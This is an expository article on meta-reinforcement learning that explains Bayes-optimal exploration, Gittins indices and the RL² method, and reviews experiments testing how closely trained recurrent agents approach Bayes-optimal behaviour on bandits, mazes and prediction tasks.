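# Learned exploration and hypothesis testing in meta-trained reinforcement learning agents

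## Exploring an unknown task: the problem and the best possible solution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Usually the agent trains on one environment and performs well only in that one. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a single agent on many environments, with several attempts at each, until it can learn an unfamiliar one by itself. After training, the weights of the agent's neural network stay frozen, and only its memory of what it tried and what happened changes from one attempt to the next.

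Such an agent has to explore because its input doesn't identify the environment it faces. It can find out only by acting, which often means giving up reward that a safer action would have brought. Decision theory defines the best possible exploration, so we can ask exactly how close the agent's learned exploration comes to it. A harder question is whether the agent gathers information only because doing so led to reward in training, or whether it could come to seek information for its own sake. We need the definition of the best possible exploration before we can address either question.

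### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential paper on meta-RL, lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps before the process ends. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

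*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an illustration. The state consists of the view of the track, the car's speed and the time since the start. The actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The reward is 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards, each scaled down according to its delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In the racing game, γ has to be below 1, since otherwise a slow lap would have the same return as a fast one.

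Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding observations that carry only part of the information in the state. A good policy then has to use the history as well as the latest observation. Hoppmann and Scholz later vary how slippery their racing track is. A driver who cannot see how wet the road is has to judge it from how the car took the last bend.

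### Tasks, attempts and blocks

The track of unknown slipperiness is a small meta-RL problem. A *task* is one environment with fixed rules and a fixed reward, and each task comes at random from a distribution. An *attempt* is one run at a task, from start to reset. A *block* is the whole series of attempts at one task. The agent keeps its memory throughout a block, then starts the next block with a new task and a blank memory.

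The literature has no standard terms for an attempt and a block. Duan and colleagues call an attempt an "episode" and a block a "trial". DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team knowingly swapped the two terms in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a meta-RL problem is a special kind of POMDP. The hidden part of the state is the identity of the task, which stays the same for the whole block. The agent observes the visible state, its last action and its last reward. The reward must be included because it is evidence about the task. For example, in a maze with a goal in an unknown place, finding no reward at one spot rules that spot out. A whole block, including resets, counts as a single long run of the POMDP.

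The best way to explore depends on which attempts the objective counts. If it adds up the returns of every attempt in the block, each exploratory step must lead to at least as much return as it gives up. If it counts only the attempts after the first K, the agent can take risks in those first K without lowering its score. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the early attempts don't count, the robot may do best to search every drawer and the pantry before it cooks anything. Otherwise, it may do better to look for utensils while a pot boils, and make do with worse ones.

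### Two processes that both go by the name of exploration

Exploration during training is easy to confuse with the trained agent's own exploration. Meta-RL has two loops. In the outer loop, a training algorithm slowly changes the agent's weights over many tasks. The algorithm needs varied data to find out which behaviour earns reward, and it usually gets that variety from randomness. An ε-greedy rule, for instance, replaces the agent's preferred action with a random one in a small fraction ε of cases. Other algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour. A human designed these rules, and they play no part in what the agent does once the weights are frozen and the rules are switched off.

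The inner loop is the adaptation that takes place in memory within a block. Here the policy itself does the exploring, and its exploration can be far more targeted than random noise because it was trained on one distribution of tasks. The robot chef opens every cabinet on its first visit to a kitchen because kitchens generally keep food in cabinets. Beck and colleagues reserve the word "exploration" for this and call the outer-loop process "meta-exploration". They acknowledge that the distinction can be unclear during training, when both loops use the same data. It is clear after training because only the policy remains, so questions about how well it explores and what drives its exploration concern only within-block exploration.

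### A worked example with two arms

The simplest tasks that require exploration are bandits, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A bandit has several arms, each with its own unknown rule for giving rewards. The agent pulls one arm at a time and has no states to move through.

An agent faces a two-armed bandit with H pulls and no discounting. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives 1 on every pull in 30% of tasks and 0 on every pull in the other 70%. The agent knows these rewards and probabilities, but not which kind of arm B it has.

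Staying with A throughout earns 0.5H. Suppose that the agent tries B first and then keeps whichever arm is better. With probability 0.3 the first pull pays 1, the agent stays with B, and the total is H. With probability 0.7 the first pull pays 0, the agent goes back to A, and the total is 0.5(H − 1). The expected total is therefore

0.3H + 0.7 × 0.5(H − 1) = 0.65H − 0.35.

| Pulls (H) | Stay with A | Try B first |
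|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |

Exploring increases expected reward when there are three or more pulls. If the agent is going to try B at all, it should do so immediately, because it learns nothing from pulling A and each pull it delays lowers its expected reward by 0.15.

Trying B first lowers the expected return on the first pull but raises it on the other nine. The first pull of B returns 0.3 on average, where A would have returned 0.5, a loss of 0.2. Over the remaining nine pulls, an agent that knows which B it has earns 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.85 on average. An agent that kept acting on its original odds would choose A each time and earn 4.5. The difference, 1.35, is the value of the information, which is the rise in expected return from using what the agent learned in later choices. Subtracting the loss of 0.2 leaves 1.15, the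 gap between 6.15 and 5 in the table.

The calculated value of information depends on the chosen baseline. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) measures it against an agent that has learned nothing so far but can still explore. With nine pulls left, that agent would try B itself and expect 5.5, so by this definition the same knowledge is worth only 0.35.

When n pulls remain, including the one the agent is about to make, the information raises the expected reward from later pulls by 0.15(n − 1) compared with acting on the original odds. Getting it still lowers the expected reward from the current pull by 0.2. At n = 1 the information is worth nothing, because the agent would learn as much about B from the last pull as from the first but would have no choices left to improve.

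Exploring is also not worthwhile, even with plenty of time, if the result cannot change a decision. If the good kind of B gives a reward of 0.4 instead of 1, a pull of B is as informative as before, because the odds of the two kinds are unchanged and the pull still reveals which one the agent has. But A gives a higher reward than either kind, so trying B is not worthwhile however many pulls the agent has.

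### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

The two-arm calculation generalises. By enlarging the state, we can treat learning about an unknown task as one large decision process whose task is known, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Lidayan and colleagues trace this idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and Martin in 1967.

In an ordinary MDP the state says where the agent is. In the BAMDP it says where the agent is and also everything that has happened so far: all the states, actions and rewards in the block up to now. From this history h and the known distribution of tasks (the prior), Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible task in the light of the evidence. Rewards and transitions in the BAMDP are averages over that posterior:

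- the reward for action a in state s after history h is the mean of R(s, a) over the tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability;
- the probability of arriving at a given next state with a given reward is the mean, with the same weights, of its probability in each task, and the new history is the old one with this step appended.

The policy with the highest expected return in this process is Bayes-optimal. No other way of exploring earns a higher average return over that distribution of tasks, counting the rewards received while learning.

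The full history is usually more than the agent needs. A *belief state* is any summary of it that is sufficient for acting well, and the posterior itself always qualifies. In the two-arm bandit the belief state is a single number, the probability that B is the good kind, and it takes only three values: 0.3 before the first pull of B, and 1 or 0 afterwards. Write V(n, b) for the best expected total with n pulls left and belief b. Then V(n, 1) = n and V(n, 0) = 0.5n, and for the undecided agent V(n, 0.3) is the larger of

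- 0.5 + V(n − 1, 0.3), for pulling A and staying undecided, and
- 0.3 × [1 + V(n − 1, 1)] + 0.7 × V(n − 1, 0), for pulling B and finding out.

Working upwards from V(0, b) = 0 reproduces the larger entry in each row of the table. Within any one task, arm B is perfectly predictable. The randomness in the second line comes entirely from uncertainty about which task the agent faces, and it disappears after one pull.

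The reward function of the BAMDP contains no term for novelty or knowledge. Information matters only because some belief states lead to better returns than others, and the optimal policy, as Lidayan and colleagues put it, has to plan through its own learning. Optimal exploration is therefore *instrumental*, meaning that the agent seeks information because it leads to something else the agent values. An agent that valued information *intrinsically*, for itself, would pull B in the version where the good kind yields only 0.4, and might pull it on the last turn as well. Designers sometimes build in a crude version of this preference by rewarding the agent for observations that it predicted badly. Lidayan and colleagues recall the well-known result that such an agent settles in front of a television that flips channels at random.

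A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore never learn the truth. With two pulls, it stays with A and ends the block without knowing what B was. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can safely eat, near a bush that is richer in one case out of ten. Whether it should crawl over to look depends on the discount factor. If later meals count for little enough, it should stay on the weed and never find out whether the bush is richer. An observer might mistake this for a lack of curiosity.

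A policy is also optimal only for a particular distribution of tasks. If B were good in only one task in ten, trying it first would yield 0.55H − 0.45 on average, which exceeds 0.5H only when there are at least ten pulls. A policy that was optimal for the original odds would therefore explore far too readily. Even a Bayes-optimal agent earns less on average than one that is told the task. Over ten pulls in the original example, an agent told the task would average 6.5 (ten when B is good, five when it is not), compared with 6.15 for the best agent that has to find out.

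Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, is a sensible method that falls short of the best possible solution. It draws one task at random from the posterior, acts as if that task were the real one, and updates on the result. In the two-arm bandit, with a fresh draw before every pull, it tries B with probability 0.3 on each turn until it has tried it once. It may therefore keep pulling A early in the block, when learning about B would help most. If it still has not tried B by the last pull, it tries B with the same probability, although there are no later pulls in which to use what it learns. Over ten pulls it averages 5.82. In larger tasks the gap can be wide. *VariBAD* (2019), a paper on training networks to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour, gives an example with six attempts of 15 steps each, in which the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as possible from the second attempt on and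 posterior sampling needs all six. Beck and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with their chef, who has to find a stove somewhere along a curved counter. The optimal chef walks the length of the counter, while a chef using posterior sampling goes straight to one spot and has to wait for the next attempt to try another.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

In theory, the BAMDP fully solves the exploration problem, but its solution can't be computed for almost any interesting task because the number of enlarged states grows exponentially with the planning horizon (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

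A compact belief state can make planning in a bandit problem much easier, but large problems remain hard. If each arm is a coin with an unknown bias, two arms and ten pulls give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. The order of the results does not affect the belief, so the wins and losses on each arm are a sufficient belief state. There are only 286 possible win-loss records, few enough for a laptop to plan over. With ten arms and a hundred pulls, however, there are about 5 × 10²¹. Planning is harder still when the agent also moves between states, because its belief must then cover everything the environment might do. Duan and colleagues observe that even updating this belief by Bayes' rule is intractable in all but the simplest cases.

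Looking only one step ahead can give wrong answers even in tiny problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows this with a puzzle about boxes. The agent already has an open box worth 10, may open others at a cost of 1 each, and keeps only one prize. Box 1 holds 14 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. Box 2 holds 18 with probability ⅕ and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open just one more box, box 1 would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But it may open the other box if the first is empty, so starting with box 2 is worth 11.4 on average and starting with box 1 only 11.3. The difference is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other versions of the puzzle.

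In the 1970s, John Gittins published an exact and almost simple solution for one family of problems. It gives each arm a number, the Gittins index, by comparing that arm alone with a guaranteed reward. For arm B of the two-arm bandit, with endless pulls and discount factor γ, the index is the guaranteed reward λ per pull that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it from now on and trying B first with λ to fall back on. This gives λ = 0.3 + 0.7γλ, so λ = 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ). At γ = 0.9 the index of B is 0.81, although its average reward is only 0.3, and the difference comes from the chance to learn. There is nothing to learn about arm A, and its index is 0.5. The rule is to pull the arm with the highest index, so the agent tries B. If γ is below about 0.57, the index of B is below 0.5 and the agent stays with A.

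The theorem is useful because it splits a problem with K arms into K problems with one arm each, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of joint records as arms are added. The index for a coin of unknown bias still has no simple formula, and in practice people approximate it.

The conditions are also strict, and Scully and Terenin quote the mathematician Tor Lattimore, who calls the setting of Gittins's theorem the "miraculous case". The arms must be independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about another, and an arm must not change while the agent pulls a different one. The rule is no longer exactly optimal if the number of pulls is fixed and payoffs are not discounted. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) works out a case with two pulls and two arms with normally distributed payoffs. The index rule chooses the less uncertain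 arm once its expected payoff leads by 0.082, while the optimal policy does so only at 0.116. For two arms and short horizons, the same paper finds the two policies almost indistinguishable in practice. Mazes, kitchens and most other tasks violate the conditions because what an agent does in one place changes what it can do next.

Where the Bayes-optimal policy can't be computed exactly, an agent can approximate it by drawing possible tasks from its current belief, simulating many futures in each, and choosing the action that does best on average. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) proves that one such method converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of samples goes to infinity. However, the agent has to run new simulations for every decision, and it needs an explicit model of what tasks are possible.

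Meta-RL moves the computation to training. It needs a supply of tasks to practise on, but no formula for the prior and no explicit posterior. Training reinforces any use of memory that raises the return over a block. If training succeeds, a single pass through the network yields an action that planning would have taken a long search to find. Doing a computation once, in training, and reusing its result is called *amortization*. In Beck and colleagues' example of a robot chef, meta-training takes far more data than preparing the robot for one kitchen would, but it is worthwhile if the robot will work in many kitchens.

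Meta-training does not guarantee that a network learns the Bayes-optimal policy, or even one close to it. A network that does explore well might be using a stored strategy or something closer to planning on the spot, and it takes separate tests to tell which. The bandit is the natural place to begin because Gittins's index provides a strong standard for comparison there, and it is where Duan and colleagues first tried their method.

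## How RL² turns reward on later attempts into exploration on earlier ones

Duan and colleagues called their method RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learner is the outer loop, here a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The fast learner is the inner loop, the procedure that the trained network carries out within a block. This procedure develops without being programmed because the slow algorithm counts reward over the whole block. An action that earns little now can therefore still raise the score if it leads to better choices later.

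### The training procedure

The agent is a recurrent neural network, which reads its inputs one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves as the agent's memory within a block. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from the training distribution and set the hidden state to its fixed starting value.
2. At each step, give the network the current observation, its last action, its last reward and a flag that is 1 if an attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise.
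3. Let the network update its hidden state and produce a probability for every action, then draw an action from those probabilities and carry it out.
4. When an attempt ends, reset the environment but leave the hidden state alone. When the last attempt ends, clear the hidden state and draw a new task.
5. After a batch of blocks, adjust the weights to raise the return summed over the block.

The flag lets the network distinguish a reset from a move caused by its own action. Duan and colleagues also tried clearing part of the hidden state after every attempt, but found no improvement.

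Beck and colleagues contrast RL² with MAML, another early method, which trains initial weights that a few ordinary learning steps can turn into a good policy. MAML must collect whole attempts before changing its behaviour, whereas an RL² network can respond to a single reward.

With n attempts of T steps each, the objective is

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], summed over all nT steps of the block,

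where θ stands for the network's weights and the expectation E averages over tasks as well as over chance events within them. Ordinary reinforcement learning stops the sum at the end of one attempt. The objective contains no bonus for novelty or knowledge.

### How later reward reaches an earlier action

Duan and colleagues trained their networks with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method. Such methods make an action more likely if the return that followed it was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. In the simplest version, the weights move in the direction

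Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|hₜ) × (Gₜ − bₜ).

Here hₜ is the history so far, as the hidden state records it, and Gₜ is the return from step t to the end of the *block*. The baseline bₜ predicts that return from the same history.

In the two-armed bandit of the previous section, the agent gets ten pulls. Arm A always gives 0.5, while arm B always gives 1 in 30% of tasks and always gives 0 in the rest. If training credited each pull only with its own reward, a first pull of B would earn 0.3 on average, compared with 0.5 for A, and the network would stop trying B. When training credits the first pull with the reward from the whole block, trying B and then keeping the better arm earns 6.15 on average, compared with 5 for staying with A, so training makes the first pull of B more likely.

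Exploring still earns less than staying with A in the seven out of ten blocks where B gives no reward. Its advantage appears only in the average over blocks, so the algorithm needs many blocks to detect it.

The credit also depends on what the network does afterwards. If it goes back to A regardless of the reward from B, pulling B first gives an average total of 0.3 + 4.5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 from always pulling A. Training therefore discourages exploration until the network starts using the results. This circularity can keep it from learning to explore at all.

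In practice, an exploratory pull can get credit through the baseline's predictions before the later rewards arrive. Duan and colleagues used a technique that mixes the rewards actually received with the baseline's predictions of future reward. With the settings they list for bandits, a reward five pulls later counts directly with a weight of only about 0.002, so most of the credit has to come from the change in the baseline's prediction. A well-trained baseline predicts 9 for the nine remaining pulls if B gave a reward of 1, and 4.5 if it gave 0. The first pull of B therefore gets an average credit of 0.3 + 5.85 = 6.15 before the network has used what it found. This works only if the baseline can also remember the outcome, and Duan and colleagues made it a recurrent network for their bandit experiments.

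### Bandits, random decision processes and mazes

The first test used bandits in which each arm gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Each arm's probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Duan and colleagues trained a network for each combination of 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, then averaged its total reward over 1,000 new bandits.

They compared it with approximate Gittins indices, Thompson sampling, and a "greedy" rule that pulls the arm with the best average so far. They also included UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus to arms it has seldom pulled. Gittins and Thompson sampling had the true distribution of payoffs to work with, and the authors tuned the adjustable settings of the baselines separately for each case. These are six of the nine cases:

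| Pulls, arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10, 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100, 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100, 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500, 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500, 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

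With ten pulls, the greedy rule does as well as Gittins, so those cases are weak evidence about exploration. The cases with 100 pulls are better evidence, because there the greedy rule does much worse than Gittins and RL² does about as well. With ten arms, RL² does slightly better than Gittins, which is possible because the Gittins rule is exactly optimal only for an infinite sequence of discounted pulls, and the indices here were approximate.

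With 500 pulls and 50 arms, RL² earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins method. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and this network matched Gittins on new bandits. The architecture could therefore represent a good enough strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Discounting may be part of the reason, because the listed discount factor of 0.99 gives the 500th reward less than 1% of the weight of the first, while the test counted all rewards equally. The training algorithm also matters. Hoppmann and Scholz cite later work in which RL² did better with PPO than with the older TRPO.

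A second set of experiments used randomly generated decision processes with ten states and five actions. Each attempt lasted ten steps, and each block contained between 10 and 100 attempts. One baseline was posterior sampling, which drew a new model of the decision process from the posterior at the start of each attempt. An optimistic variant was the strongest baseline on long blocks.

With ten attempts, RL² earned 156.2, ahead of 138.1 for posterior sampling and 150.2 for the best baseline. With 100 attempts, RL² earned 1,913.7, behind 1,939.5 for posterior sampling and 1,973.9 for its optimistic variant. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well on short blocks because it started exploiting sooner. Ten attempts provide only 100 steps of experience, far too few to learn what all five actions do in all ten states, so a method that keeps exploring will waste much of the block. As in the bandits,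 RL² lost its lead when blocks were long and the outer loop's problem was harder.

The third experiment tested whether the method works from images. The agent saw a 3D maze from the inside and had to find a target. It received +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. Each block had two attempts at the same maze, each up to 250 steps long. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 layouts and tested on 1,000 others.

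In the best training run, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and second attempts 39.1, so the network was using what it had found. But in 8.3% of mazes, the second attempt took longer. Sometimes the network found the target, forgot the target's location, and searched the maze again. Results also varied greatly between training runs, depending on the random initial weights.

These experiments show that the networks remember and use what they find, but they don't separately test whether the networks will give up reward for information. In the maze, the agent has to search during the first attempt anyway to get that attempt's reward. In a bandit with independent arms, an unfamiliar arm may also turn out to be the best one.

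### A poorly paid arm that reveals the best one

A bandit task in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) separates the two motives. The team, most of them at DeepMind, had independently developed essentially the same method as RL² at about the same time, but with a different kind of recurrent network and a different policy-gradient algorithm, advantage actor-critic.

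The bandit has eleven arms, and the agent gets five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The target changes at random from block to block. Arm 11 always pays a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. Since arm 11 never pays more than 1, the only reason to pull it is to learn which arm is the target.

On the first pull, an ordinary arm yields an average reward of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while arm 11 yields only 0.55. But an agent that starts with arm 11 can then pull the target four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the ordinary arms in turn, staying with the target if it finds it, averages 11. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used in training, these totals are about 12.4 and 6.8, respectively.

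The trained network pulled arm 11 first and then the target arm on all four remaining pulls, which is the optimal strategy. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched among the ordinary arms, because it always pulls the arm that would be best in some particular task, and arm 11 is not the best arm in any task.

This is direct evidence that reward over a block is enough to train a network to give up immediate reward for information. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to seek information, because the informative arm was number 11 in every block, so the network never had to find it. Training could have stored a fixed routine in the weights of pulling arm 11, reading off another arm's number from the result, and pulling that arm.

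Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow ran with monkeys. The network saw two unfamiliar images and had to choose one by turning towards it. One image gave +1 and the other −1 throughout the block, while their positions on the screen changed at random. The first choice could only be a guess, but its outcome revealed which image was rewarded. From the second choice on, the trained network always picked that image, whether its guess had been right or wrong. Training was unreliable, though. Only 43% of runs reached top performance with the best settings, and only 26% did with a simpler network.

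### Signs of planning in the two-step task

The procedure a network learns can differ from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues tested this with the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish two ways of choosing actions. A *model-free* learner repeats actions that led to reward, while a *model-based* learner predicts the likely outcomes of its actions and uses those predictions to choose the best one.

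In the first step, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. These reward probabilities swap between the states at random from block to block, but each action's transition probabilities never change.

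Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands in X even though action 2 usually leads elsewhere, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner will tend to repeat action 2 because it was followed by reward. A model-based learner will switch to action 1, because X is now the good state with probability 0.9 and action 1 is more likely to lead there. With these probabilities, action 1 leads to a reward 66% of the time, compared with 34% for action 2.

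The trained network switched in such cases, and its overall pattern of choices was the one that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of model-based control, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. But Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the network plans. A model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably, and they suspect that their network does this. The rule "after a reward in X, choose action 1; after a reward in Y, choose action 2" would be enough. Because the odds of reaching each state are the same in all blocks, the network can learn this rule once during training and store it.

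The two-step task also reveals little about exploration. Exactly one state is good, so visiting either one is equally informative about both, and the agent has no reason to give up reward to learn. The task tests how the network uses evidence but, unlike the bandit with the revealing arm, it doesn't test whether the network will give up reward to get that evidence.

### Why the exact optimum is Bayes-optimal

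A mathematical argument explains why this kind of training should lead towards Bayes-optimal exploration. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, start from the quantity that a Bayesian decision-maker minimises, the expected loss over all possible tasks:

Σ_M P(M) Σ_τ P(τ|M) ℓ(π; τ).

P(M) is the prior probability of task M, τ is a sequence of events in that task, and ℓ is the loss of strategy π on that sequence. For most task distributions this sum is far too large to calculate. Meta-training draws N tasks from the prior, runs one block in each, and lowers the average loss

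(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π; τᵢ).

A Monte Carlo estimate is an average over random samples that approximates an exact sum. As the number of samples N grows, the estimate approaches the Bayesian expected loss, and a strategy that minimises one also minimises the other.

The two-step task shows how a network can come to act on posterior probabilities that nobody calculates. In 1,000 training blocks where the network visits X first, X is the good state in about 500. The first visit is rewarded in 450 of these and in 50 of the other 500. X is therefore the good state in 450 of the 500 blocks with a rewarded first visit, or 90%, which is the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives. A second visit to X will be rewarded in 450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 410 of these 500 blocks, or 82%. A network that learns how often reward follows this history will arrive at 82% without using Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues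 describe the training data as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule".

The same holds for returns. The average return after an action, across all training blocks that share a history, is the action's value in the Bayes-adaptive decision process, given the network's later behavior. The network can't distinguish these blocks, so it must use one policy for all of them. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it takes the action with the highest such value after every possible history. Learning to act is still harder than learning to predict, because the right actions are unknown at the start. Training has to improve the policy while estimating its returns, and the data change as the policy does.

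The result also depends on the objective. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to imitate an expert who knows the task will learn Thompson sampling instead. In the bandit with the revealing arm, an expert who knows the target never pulls arm 11, so a network that imitates this expert never learns to pull it either. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network to imitate the Gittins method, because that method has to learn about the arms by pulling them.

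### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes RL² as mimicking the Bayes-optimal policy on the condition that meta-learning has converged to its optimum. The imitation experiment with 50 arms is a clear case of training falling short of a strategy that the network could have carried out. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) investigated how close trained networks come to the optimum on simple tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

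The network also needs enough memory to distinguish all histories that call for different behaviour. In a simple bandit, it only needs to store the number of wins and losses on each arm, but in tasks with no such summary, the number of histories it must distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the block. Ortega and colleagues add that training does not force the network to find the most compact record.

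Finally, the test tasks must come from the training distribution, and training must sample that distribution well. Beck and colleagues consider poor performance outside it a major weakness of RL². In Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments, networks trained on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities added up to 1 did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms. The first group had learned to treat a result from one arm as evidence about the other, which is wrong when the arms are independent.

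Networks trained on pairs with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 transferred to the harder pair of 0.4 and 0.6, where they performed about as well as networks trained on that pair. Blocks longer than those in training can also cause trouble, since the hidden state may reach values it never reached before. When Duan and colleagues gave their maze agent five attempts instead of the two it had trained on, successful attempts in the small mazes became slightly longer again, from 39.1 steps on the second attempt to 43.9 on the fifth.

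## What the agent's memory records, and how close it comes to Bayes-optimal

If RL² training found the exact optimum of its objective, the network would explore as a Bayes-optimal agent does. Researchers can check how close training comes to this optimum, and what the network stores in its hidden state, on tasks small enough to solve exactly. They run a trained network and an optimal agent on the same history and compare them.

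### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 such tasks, with blocks of 20 steps. In ten of them, the network only had to predict. In one, each block had a new coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the network output a probability of heads before each flip. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, two with payoffs of 0 or 1 and two with normally distributed payoffs.

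The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to hold information over many steps. Their memory held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, although an optimal agent needs only two to four. The prediction networks learned from the errors in their forecasts, while the bandit networks learned from reward alone.

For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the gap between the network's forecasts and the optimal agent's by adding up the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence over the block. The divergence is zero when two forecasts agree and grows as they differ. For the bandits, they compared total rewards rather than action probabilities, because two arms can be equally good, and then any choice between them is optimal.

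By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. The ten behaved differently early in training and then converged on nearly the same behaviour. They also did well on blocks of 30 steps, although they had trained on blocks of 20.

The benchmark for the bandits was the Gittins index rule, which is very nearly optimal for two arms and short blocks. The main reservation is that these bandits are easy. None of the 14 tasks is as hard as the bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, on which RL² did much worse than the Gittins rule.

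Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without a recurrent memory, which received only a window of recent steps as input. Performance was much worse with short windows. In some tasks, a window as long as the block brought performance almost up to the LSTM's level, but in others performance levelled off below it. Even a well-trained network can therefore miss the optimum if its architecture cannot carry or use the necessary record.

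### Translating one memory into another

Two agents can behave identically while remembering different things. Suppose one agent predicts coin flips by keeping a count of heads and tails. After heads, tails, heads, its record is (2, 1), and if all biases were equally likely at the start, the probability of another head is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A second agent stores the whole sequence and counts the heads and tails whenever it has to predict, so it always makes the same predictions as the first.

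Computer scientists compare such machines by asking whether one can *simulate* the other. Machine M simulates machine N if a fixed rule φ translates every state of N into a state of M and meets two conditions:

- if an input takes N from one state to another, the same input takes M from the translation of the first to the translation of the second;
- M gives the same output from a translated state as N gives from the original.

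The counting agent simulates the listing agent. Here φ counts heads and tails, so HTH becomes (2, 1). If another head follows, the list becomes HTHH, the counter moves to (3, 1), and φ still maps one to the other. But the listing agent does not simulate the counting agent, because φ would have to turn (2, 1) into one particular sequence, while the listing agent could be in any of three states: HTH, THH or HHT. This indicates that the listing agent remembers more than it needs.

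The states of a neural network are continuous, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. They reduced the network's memory to the two to four components that captured most of its variation. They then trained another small network to act as φ on 500 blocks and tested it on 500 new ones. The *state dissimilarity* is the distance between the translated states and the real ones. The *output dissimilarity* is the change in predictions or rewards when an agent acts from a translated state.

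The optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, with small dissimilarities of both kinds. The networks did not always simulate the optimal agents, because their outputs sometimes changed noticeably when they acted from translated states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks, like the listing agent, represent HTH and THH as separate states, since training does not reward merging them. The method may also have contributed, because they inserted a translated state into a network by setting the leading components and filling in average values for the rest, which would erase anything the network stored there.

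State similarity is weak evidence by itself. In the bandits, untrained networks often scored about as well on it as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, so its memory already contains the whole sequence in scrambled form. A flexible φ can then extract the wins and losses, although the network has never learned to use them. Output similarity is harder to achieve by accident, because the translated state must also lead to equally good choices.

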